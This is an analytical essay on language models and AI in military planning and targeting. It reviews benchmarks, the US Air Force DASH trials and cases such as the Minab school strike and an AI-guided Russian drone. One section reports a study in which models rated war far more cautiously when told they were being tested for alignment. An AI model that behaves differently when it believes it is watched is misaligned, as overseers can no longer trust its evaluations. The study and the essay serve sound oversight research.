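These results do not show that people would do better. The study includes no human-written briefs, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. A scenario has 110 desirable points on average, so a 3,000-word brief has room for about 27 words on each, and a competent staff might well leave many of them out. The experts who wrote the items could also consult later products of a finished analysis, which the models never saw. Some omissions look harmless. For example, Claude Opus 5 lost marks for writing "willing regional partners" where the packet named seven governments.

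The word limit explains only part of the shortfall. Without it, GPT-6 Astra wrote about three times as much, and its score rose from 0.49 to 0.56. Setting models to reason for longer had a less consistent effect, changing scores by at most 0.08 and sometimes lowering them.

The marking is reasonably trustworthy. Four trained planners graded a sample of the same items, and GPT-5.6's marks matched the majority view 78 per cent of the time, which makes it about as reliable as another planner. But the planners agreed with one another only moderately and split two against two on 26 of 190 items, so small differences between models mean little. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists it among the companies building Thunderforge, a planning system for US commands, and such a company could benefit from low scores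 for off-the-shelf models. Scale AI has published the packets, items and verdicts, so rivals can check them.

### Knowing a rule and noticing that it applies

Language models are good at recalling the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them now old, on 519 three-option multiple-choice questions based on US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

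One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The right answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, and a model can choose it without having any idea whether 15 deaths would be excessive. The question also announces that civilian harm is the issue, so there is nothing to notice. Accuracy was lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees, and Johns and colleagues warn that a high score is no sign of readiness for autonomous use. (Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions and models from the same families then answered them, although people checked each one against its source.)

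*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on situations rather than rules, using 136 engagements from wars since 1945. It replaces the names of countries with labels such as "Nation A" and asks each model to draft a plan as the commander. The scenarios contain legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites and infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models applied them to the plans.

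The table gives results for five of the nine models. Compliance is the share of legal constraints that the plans respected, and identification is the share that the model mentioned. Decision quality, scored out of 1, covers target choice, force allocation, timing and the protection of the commander's own troops.

| Model | Compliance | Identification | Decision quality, open country | Decision quality, towns |
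|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 76% | 70% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 39% | 30% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 31% | 25% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Claude Opus 4.6's 92 per cent compliance rate applies to individual constraints, so the share of plans that respect every constraint may be lower. If a plan involved five constraints and the errors were independent, Claude Opus 4.6 would respect all five about 66 per cent of the time (0.92⁵), and Llama-3.2-3B about 0.3 per cent of the time.

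How often the models comply with constraints closely tracks how often they identify them, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to recognise a constraint rather than from ignoring one the model had recognised. The large models tended to make mistakes on fine questions of proportionality, while the small ones frequently approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning their legal protection.

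Ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain this. In Johns and colleagues' test, LLaMA 3 8B, a fairly small model from 2024, answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly. It is larger than the small models in WARBENCH, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can know that hospitals are protected and still not apply the rule to a particular hospital. What critics of military AI call common sense is largely the ability to apply a known rule to a particular case without being prompted.

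Li and colleagues' check on the large models they used as judges supports the same conclusion. Five models and a group of experts marked the same plans from 27 scenarios. With the experts' checklists, the models agreed with the experts' verdicts 89 per cent of the time on average. When the models had to make their own legal judgement instead, agreement fell to 71 per cent, and they judged a fifth of the lawful plans unlawful. Twenty-seven scenarios is a small sample, but the drop appeared in all five models.

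The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. Claude and GPT-5.4 ranked first and second for compliance, and DeepSeek ranked first among the large open models, which anyone can download. Favouritism could explain these rankings, but the three models may also have performed well. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested their own judges for favouritism and found a bias of no more than 0.03 on their scale, so favouritism is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points between large and small models.

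The scenarios were disguised, but the commercial models still refused every one based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any based on equally violent wars in the former Soviet Union. If the models could recognise the conflict despite the disguise, they may also have known how some of the battles ended. Li and colleagues looked for memorised material and discarded what they found, but one of their two checks works only on open models. The pattern of refusals also suggests that models refuse because a topic is sensitive, in which case an army can learn little about their legal judgement from what they refuse.

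All nine models did worse in towns and in irregular wars. Claude Opus 4.6's decision quality was 0.93 in wars between states and 0.75 in hybrid conflicts, where it is hard to tell who is fighting. Human commanders presumably find such conflicts harder too, so without their scores for comparison, the drop is not evidence of brittleness, and neither was Maven's drop in snow. But the models' plans were still worst in the surroundings where most buses are.

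Drinkall's 2025 simulations are mainly of historical interest now because they used GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each of 90 runs, one model played all six countries in an air crisis for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose three actions for each country from a list of 30, five of which were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 chose at least one such strike in 17 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 67 per cent.

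These breach rates make the strikes sound more common than they were. In a run of 252 choices, LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets an average of 3.5 times, whereas a player choosing at random would have done so 42 times. An army would still dismiss an officer who ordered three or four such strikes in two weeks. The average civilian toll that Drinkall assigned to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose during the crises, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

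The menu labelled the hospital as civilian, so the models did not have to identify it themselves. Their failure was one of restraint, and everyday knowledge would not have prevented it. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, because half of its options were attacks. He also had no human players for comparison.

### Missing and conflicting reports

Commanders seldom have briefings as complete as those in a benchmark. Li and colleagues removed increasing shares of the sentences from their scenarios and retested the models. Claude Opus 4.6's decision quality fell from 0.84 with the full text to 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing.

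Some of this decline is unavoidable, since no planner can allocate forces against a unit that is no longer in the briefing. But Li and colleagues report that, once much of the text had gone, the models relied on whatever simple measure remained instead of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification. If the briefing still included troop numbers but not the terrain or the position of civilians, they often reduced the whole problem to comparing troop numbers.

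An analyst who doesn't know who is on a bus can ask to watch for another hour. The models could have recommended something similar, but the marking rewarded choosing targets and allocating forces, so there was little incentive to do so. Li and colleagues' account of this behaviour also comes from reading the plans, and they don't report how often it happened.

Conflicting reports hurt performance more than missing ones. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other, which fits Salimi's finding that models rarely revised their first hypothesis as evidence came in. This is a serious fault in war, where the enemy deliberately plants false reports.

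Five of the nine models had a mode for writing out their reasoning before answering. Using it raised their legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, but raised decision quality by only 0.02. Li and colleagues think compliance improved because the models had to state the legal constraints before deciding. They suggest instructing models to list three such constraints before recommending anything, which would take almost no extra effort.

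Reasoning for longer brought no such steady gain in mission analysis. This may be because the law of war provides a short list of things to check, and a model that goes through the list will catch more of them. There is no such list for what a commander might need to know, as the repaired trucks showed.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH, that compared software tools with people doing the same work. None of the tests described so far made that comparison. Software companies and an Air Force team supplied the tools, and it is unclear how many of the tools used language models.

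DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, covered only the choice of the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the machines produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The machines were about 400 times as fast per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The general added that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

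Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, written for the Air Force's public affairs office, is more favourable and reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". The two accounts are compatible if people also produced unworkable plans, which the next trial suggests they did. In at least one case, 70 per cent of the software's recommendations were valid, and Henley reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised this to an estimated figure of over 90 per cent.

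As an example of an error, the general described a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software left out a relevant fact rather than inventing one, so "hallucination" is the wrong word. Most of the failures in mission analysis were of the same kind. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and the general expected later versions to include such factors. They probably can, since a rule to check the weather is easy to add once somebody has thought of it.

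Speed also loses some of its value if people must check the results. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 per cent were invalid, each problem had about 90 bad solutions among the good ones.

In DASH-3, in September 2025, people and machines produced fuller plans, such as for carrying out an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, or protecting a disabled and drifting navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The machines took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

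This is the strongest evidence against premise (3) in any of these tests. The problems crossed several fields and were new to both the people and the software, and the best tool did far better than trained officers. Colonel John Ohlund, who was in charge, gave the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the participants outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of material beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it, a problem Ohlund said the computer did not have.

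The winning tool's developers had also put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. Much as in McCarthy's example of the trip to the airport, people had already chosen and arranged the relevant facts. The software then combined them quickly and without leaving any out. That is valuable, but it is a different skill from working out which facts matter.

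The 97 per cent figure is for the best of six company tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for people in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best human team, or to compare the two averages, but neither account includes those figures.

Neither account defines "viable", but Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the plans covered risk, fuel, time, the make-up of the force and routes, all of which affect whether a plan succeeds as a military operation. Neither account mentions civilian harm, legality or political consequences as part of the test. A plan to bomb the substation could therefore have been judged viable and tactically valid without anyone considering the hospital.

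The general's example in DASH-2 concerned weather, which was not fully part of DASH-3 either. The simulation could not handle it, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97 per cent figure therefore does not show that anybody had fixed the infrared error. Ohlund's team reported seeing no hallucinations, but that does not show how many omissions there were. One participant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

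Despite the headline figures, Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

### One sentence about being tested

All these results would be misleading if models behaved differently when they were being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as either low or high, which gives 32 possible situations. He gave every model each situation ten times unchanged and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

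The sentence contains no information about the war, yet average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for all 20 models, by between 5 and 27 points. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which then answered zero almost every time.

The sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' ratings. Chupilkin measured how far each model's rating moved when one fact switched from low to high. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it. Most of this shift came from success and domestic support losing influence, although it looks like greater concern for civilians. After he adjusted for the narrower range of answers, the average weight on civilian victims rose so little that it may not have changed at all.

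Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence may simply have hinted at what sort of answer the questioner wanted, and a person hearing it might also have become more careful. He used one unusually blunt sentence and a very simple description of a war, and he did not register his plan in advance. But 12,800 answers that all point the same way leave little doubt that the effect is real for these models.

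This implies that a score on the other tests measures a model's behaviour under one wording. A benchmark scenario about human shields looks much like a test of values. If models respond to that resemblance as they did to Chupilkin's sentence, WARBENCH overstates how lawful their plans would be in ordinary military use. Nobody has measured whether they respond this way. Chupilkin's sentence also affected some models five times as much as others, so the ranking of models could change with the wording.

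Mission analysis may suffer less, since there is no obvious reason for a model to omit a port or a deadline when a prompt looks like a test. But a model that understates the chance of success in such cases could still write a poorer brief. Chupilkin recommends that safety audits compare prompts that announce a test with prompts that don't, and systematically vary the facts to see which ones change the answers.

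The experiment is also direct evidence for the brittleness half of premise (3) as it applies to language models. The models changed their judgement about a war because of an irrelevant sentence. This kind of failure can arise more often than a vehicle detector's failure in snow, because an army writes new instructions for its software much more often than it meets new weather. The same sensitivity can be useful, since an instruction to consider civilians or list legal constraints can improve the answers. But it also gives whoever writes the standing instructions a large and mostly invisible influence on the recommendations.

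### Models small enough to fit on a weapon

The models that do best in these tests run in data centres. A weapon out of contact with its base can use only the computer it carries, so Li and colleagues ran their three small models on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. They also compressed the models by storing each parameter (one of the numbers a model learns in training) in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the storage to a quarter.

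| Small model | Compliance, 16-bit | Compliance, 4-bit | Seconds per decision, 16-bit | Seconds per decision, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 31 | 20 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 29 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 27 | 17 |

Compressing the models more than halved their legal compliance, and they still met Li and colleagues' five-second target for a decision in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 240 metres in 17 seconds. The delay would matter less for a weapon that circles for hours, but legal compliance would be just as important.

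The large models in WARBENCH complied 76 to 92 per cent of the time. But performance depends on more than size. In the mission analysis test, Gemma 4 31B, a small open model by current standards, came last with 38 per cent of items right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's leading models of early 2026, got only 41 per cent. Even Gemma is too big for most weapons. Its 31 billion parameters would take up 15.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, nearly all of the laptop's graphics memory.

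The gap between small and large models almost disappears on Johns and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge. Qwen 2.5 7B, with about seven billion parameters, scored 91 per cent, against 95 per cent for the best models. A developer who tested an onboard model only on legal knowledge could easily conclude that it was nearly as good as a large one, and miss the difference that appears when the model has to find the legal problem for itself.

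Small models will improve. Two of the three small models tested in WARBENCH date from 2024, and the newest, Qwen3.5-4B, complied most often, though by only 3.5 percentage points. Engineers could also train a small model for a single kind of mission, and it might do much better within that mission, though none of these tests included such a model. It would be another narrow system, and somebody would still have to foresee what the mission will involve.

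For now, premise (3) has weakened most for the software that planning staffs use and hardly at all for weapons. A large model can connect a substation with a hospital, though it often fails to do so unless asked, and the staff who read its plan may be able to add what it left out. An autonomous weapon out of contact has no staff to check its output, and the models small enough to run on it are the ones that approved strikes on hospitals. A weapon with a working link could send a query to a large model at headquarters, but it could also send that query to an officer.

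## Wartime errors and what caused them

Real targeting errors usually combine several faults, whereas a test with an invented scenario can isolate one at a time. Commentators tend to call all of these errors "AI mistakes". Five causes are easy to confuse, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What it would look like with the bus | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | A detector labels the bus an army truck | A better sensor or detector, or a second look |
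| Outdated data | A database still lists the bus as a troop carrier after the army has returned it | A fresh check of the record |
| Missing context | The army's trucks are back from repair, but the report of this is in another office's files | A link between the files, or somebody who thinks to ask |
| False inference | The bus stopped near a barracks, so an analyst wrongly concludes that soldiers got on | Thinking of other explanations |
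| Trusting or rushing | A commander approves the strike because the software ranked the bus highly | Time to check, and the habit of doing so |

One error can have several of these causes. If a strike would not have happened without both an old record and a hurried approval, the question of whether "the AI" or "the people" caused it has no single answer. Common sense helps most with missing context and false inference. It can also lead someone to doubt an old record, but it helps little with a blurred image.

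### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar and classifies them with software. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry published its findings in 2004 and listed many contributing factors.

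The radar tracked a real object in the right place. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the programmed criteria. Those criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

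This was misperception in a broad sense, since the system tracked the object correctly but put it in the wrong class. Critics of military AI often cite the case, and it is good evidence that automated classification can kill the wrong people. But engineers had written the classification rule by hand, so the case is not evidence about systems that learn from data.

Missing context and trust in the system's output both contributed to the error. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have explained the object. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms.

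Someone reasoning as Petrov did might have asked where the missile had come from. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and Iraq's air force did not fly in that war. But it was only the third day of the war, and the crew had a minute to act and no view of the wider airspace, so they were badly placed to reason this way. Waiting might have worked just as well, because the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

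### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls differ. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg's report on the Pentagon's internal inquiry put the number of children killed at 123, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total at more than 150 people.

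The state media figure for children alone is higher than Amnesty's total. The other three counts are consistent with one another, so the best-supported estimate is more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

The United States has not published the inquiry or officially disclosed whether it used AI to select or check this target. Most of what follows comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN.

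The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. SAN reports that satellite images from 2013 show the two together, and that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets, which still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

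The best-supported causes are therefore outdated data and missing context, because the correction existed but did not reach the people who needed it. There is no sign of misperception, since the images showed a school and the analyst who looked at them noticed the change.

The database entry worked much like the default rule from the frame problem. Such a rule depends on someone recording every change in the right place, and here the only change anyone recorded was in the wrong place.

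#### Warnings and trust

Officials described two further failures, in accounts that seem hard to reconcile. According to SAN's summary, CNN's sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian target records were outdated and needed review, but senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Bloomberg's sources said some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for the school.

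Both accounts could be true if the warnings concerned only the age of the records. A commander who read "This entry needs review" would know that the information might be wrong, but not that the site had a football pitch. A commander with hundreds of such warnings could dismiss them as routine, whereas a note reading "possible school" would have been much harder to ignore. Neither the wording of the warnings nor the number of records that carried them is public.

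Officals also blamed the order to open with an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff too. ProPublica, cited by SAN, reported that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one before officials refilled a handful of posts.

#### What part AI played

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a March Washington Post report that Maven was generating and prioritising targets during the Iran operation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped staff process information and that people kept final authority over what to attack. Public reporting does not show that AI chose the school or that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it "is not responsible for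 the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

If Palantir's statement is accurate, staff were relying on a check that the system did not provide. A competent human assistant preparing a file on the site would probably mention, unasked, that nobody had properly reviewed the entry for years. Staff who expect the same of software are assuming it has common sense, and its fluency probably makes that assumption easier. A program could provide the check without common sense by comparing two databases, listing the sites where they disagree and blocking those sites until somebody has resolved the conflict.

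Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source in Bloomberg's report. Whether these tools would have found the 2019 note depends on whether they can read the system that holds it.

Minab therefore gives little support to premise (3), that learned systems lack common sense and fail when conditions change. A person supplied the necessary common sense in 2019, but the organisation failed to use it. The case supports premise (1) much better, because the missiles apparently hit the place that planners had chosen, and no sensor on a missile could have corrected that decision.

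It also bears on the legal duty to verify targets. The US government already had information that the site had changed, so it is hard to argue that finding out was not feasible. Amnesty said the evidence indicated a failure to take "all feasible precautions". The UN-backed mission examined this strike and another in Lamerd that killed 22 people, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

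### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a very different failure. In spring 2026, while the United States was fighting Iran, US forces received a false report that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest. An analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air.

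Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had helped produce it, and stopped the operation, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN's sources did not name these officials, and it is unclear why they took a closer look. The safeguards worked, though very late, if this was a routine check before any boarding, but the military was lucky if somebody just happened to be curious.

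#### From an answer to a report

False inference is the clearest cause here. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that the material the chatbot misidentified remains undisclosed, so it is impossible to say how foolish the mistake was. The manifest might have listed a substance with both civilian and nuclear uses, which would have taken expertise to recognise. The inference itself would show a lack of common sense only if the manifest listed something that anybody would have recognised as harmless.

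Press summaries also differ on who combined the evidence. Most say the chatbot merged open sources with secret signals intelligence, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied the combined material. An analyst who had chosen the inputs could have checked whether each one supported the conclusion. If the chatbot had found some of them, the analyst might not have known which source the claim rested on.

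The second use of AI may have added no new mistakes, but it made the error more dangerous because it formatted an unchecked answer as finished intelligence. Language models made a similar mistake in Scale AI's mission-analysis test, where they often presented unconfirmed reports as facts. In this case, a person also had the chance to label the claim as unconfirmed and apparently didn't.

Readers also needed to know where the claim came from, because base rates matter here as they did for the launcher detector. To use invented numbers, suppose a chatbot correctly flags 90 per cent of ships that carry nuclear weapons components and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others.

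| Share of the ships checked that carry such components | Correct alerts per 100,000 ships | False alerts per 100,000 ships | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | about 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 99 | about 90% |

The top row might describe a chatbot that checks every manifest, and the bottom row an analyst who asks only about ships that other evidence has already made suspicious. A commander should ask for more evidence in the first case but could reasonably prepare to board in the second. If a report leaves out how the alert arose, the commander can't tell from it which case applies.

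Trust and haste were also causes. The analyst passed on the answer, and the commanders acted on it before anybody had traced it to its source. Some intelligence officials told CNN that adopting AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and one source said similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that experts pointed to the lack of a common standard for verifying AI-generated information.

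Common sense would have helped most by leading the officials to ask "how do we know this?" sooner than they did. The question requires no knowledge of nuclear materials, and a newspaper editor would ask it of a reporter who brought in such a story.

All of these accounts depend on CNN's anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command commented. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The Maritime Executive wrote, more cautiously, that boarding the ship would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

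### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with AI software on board exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

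According to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, which reports the Times's findings, the operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, the software selected the exact target, most probably propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise and attack. In earlier drones, a remote pilot picked the target and AI handled only the final approach.

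The drone did not reach the tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

#### How investigators know

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. The wreckage had no antenna but contained a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. The missing antenna makes radio control unlikely, but a drone following a programmed route would not need an antenna either. The Times argues that such a drone would not need the Nvidia computer. A simple autopilot would not, but this drone used terrain images stored on the computer to navigate by landmarks. A drone that only steered itself to a fixed point by camera might carry similar hardware.

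The software is therefore the most important evidence. The computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they had examined its programming and found the types of object the drone could recognise and attack. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were Jetson Orins. That verifies the hardware but not the officials' reading of the code. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, although that doesn't make its technical findings wrong.

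Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system if the findings prove correct. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* includes this condition, but some English summaries leave it out.

#### What went wrong

The public evidence does not show why the drone hit the wall. It may have misjudged the building's height, but a gust of wind or a mechanical fault could also have caused the crash. A Ukrainian drone expert said the developers had trained it in virtual reality, so differences between simulated and real streets are another possible cause.

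The city has since become harder for such software to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that the city's defences include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting exploits the software's brittleness to protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise its target may come down somewhere else. It is unclear whether this petrol station had any sheeting on 6 July.

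Many animals can avoid a wall, and doing so does not take the kind of common sense relevant to targeting. That common sense would have mattered more for noticing people below and understanding that an explosion there would kill them. The developers may have given the drone no way to recognise people, or no instruction to turn away from them. Either would have been a design choice, since a drone could in principle abort when it detects a person, even if it understood nothing about shelter or fear.

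The larger failure of judgement came earlier, when people chose a petrol station in a city as the destination. Local air-defence officials told the Times that Russia had tested these drones on military recruitment centres and on civilian targets, including propane tanks at petrol stations. If that is right, a more accurate drone would have hit the tanks and might have killed more people. A human pilot with the same orders might have done the same.

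El País also reports the opposing view that future weapons should be required to have AI, because a weapon that can examine its target before striking is safer than a shell that can't. The argument is sound only if the software can call off a strike based on what it detects. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators described software that used the camera to find something to attack.

### What case reports cannot show

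These cases show that particular failures can happen, but not how often, because calculating an error rate requires a count of all the decisions as well as the bad ones.

The Patriot's error rate during the invasion of Iraq depends on what the errors are counted against. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, which suggests that a pilot had little to fear on any one flight. But those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven missiles and aircraft that Patriots engaged, which suggests that a crew about to fire had good reason to hesitate.

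For Minab, even the number of errors is unknown. If the school was the only wrong target among the first 1,000, the error rate was 0.1 per cent. If only one wrong strike in fifty becomes public, that one known case implies a rate of 5 per cent. A strike that kills more than 100 children attracts journalists, satellite analysts and a UN mission, but one that kills a farmer beside an empty warehouse may never be investigated. The case of the Chinese ship became public only because people talked to CNN.

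Successes are even harder to count. If software had flagged another school in time, planners would have removed it from the target list and there would have been nothing to report. An analyst who overruled a bad recommendation would also have left nothing to report. Armies also publicise successes they are proud of and keep others secret, so adding the published successes to the published failures would not correct the bias.

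Finally, a case report doesn't show what people would have done without the machine. Without Maven, planners in the Iran war would still have had the outdated database, and people have made comparable errors without AI, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But the planners might also have produced fewer targets and had longer to check each one. Without a chatbot, the analyst might have read the manifest correctly, or might never have got round to reading it. To find out which is more likely, an army would have to give similar cases to staff with and without the software and count each group's mistakes.

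## Whether machines can still do better than people at specific targeting tasks

The best argument for machine targeting depends on whether a machine would make fewer fatal mistakes than the person it replaces. Its supporters can therefore accept that machines lack common sense. No army is known to have published such a comparison for lethal strikes, though the DASH trials compared machines with people at planning.

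Writers disagree about how good the machine would have to be. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that it would have to be perfect, because we can expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the US research organisation CNA, answers that soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen killed civilians by mistake. He asks instead whether a machine would pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier. Whether a machine would pass that test, and by how much, may depend on the setting.

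### Arkin's case

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can make it wait. They can also build it without fear or anger and give it more sensors than a person has.

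Arkin supported this with a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten soldiers and Marines reported hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each intended shot against coded rules of war and blocks any that break them. He had narrow missions in mind, such as clearing a building, and has supported a moratorium until robots meet the standard.

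He also hoped that robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to fit new information into the story one already expects. The term is associated with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A program that used the recorded altitude would not have made that mistake, though it might still have failed to recognise the aircraft as an airliner.

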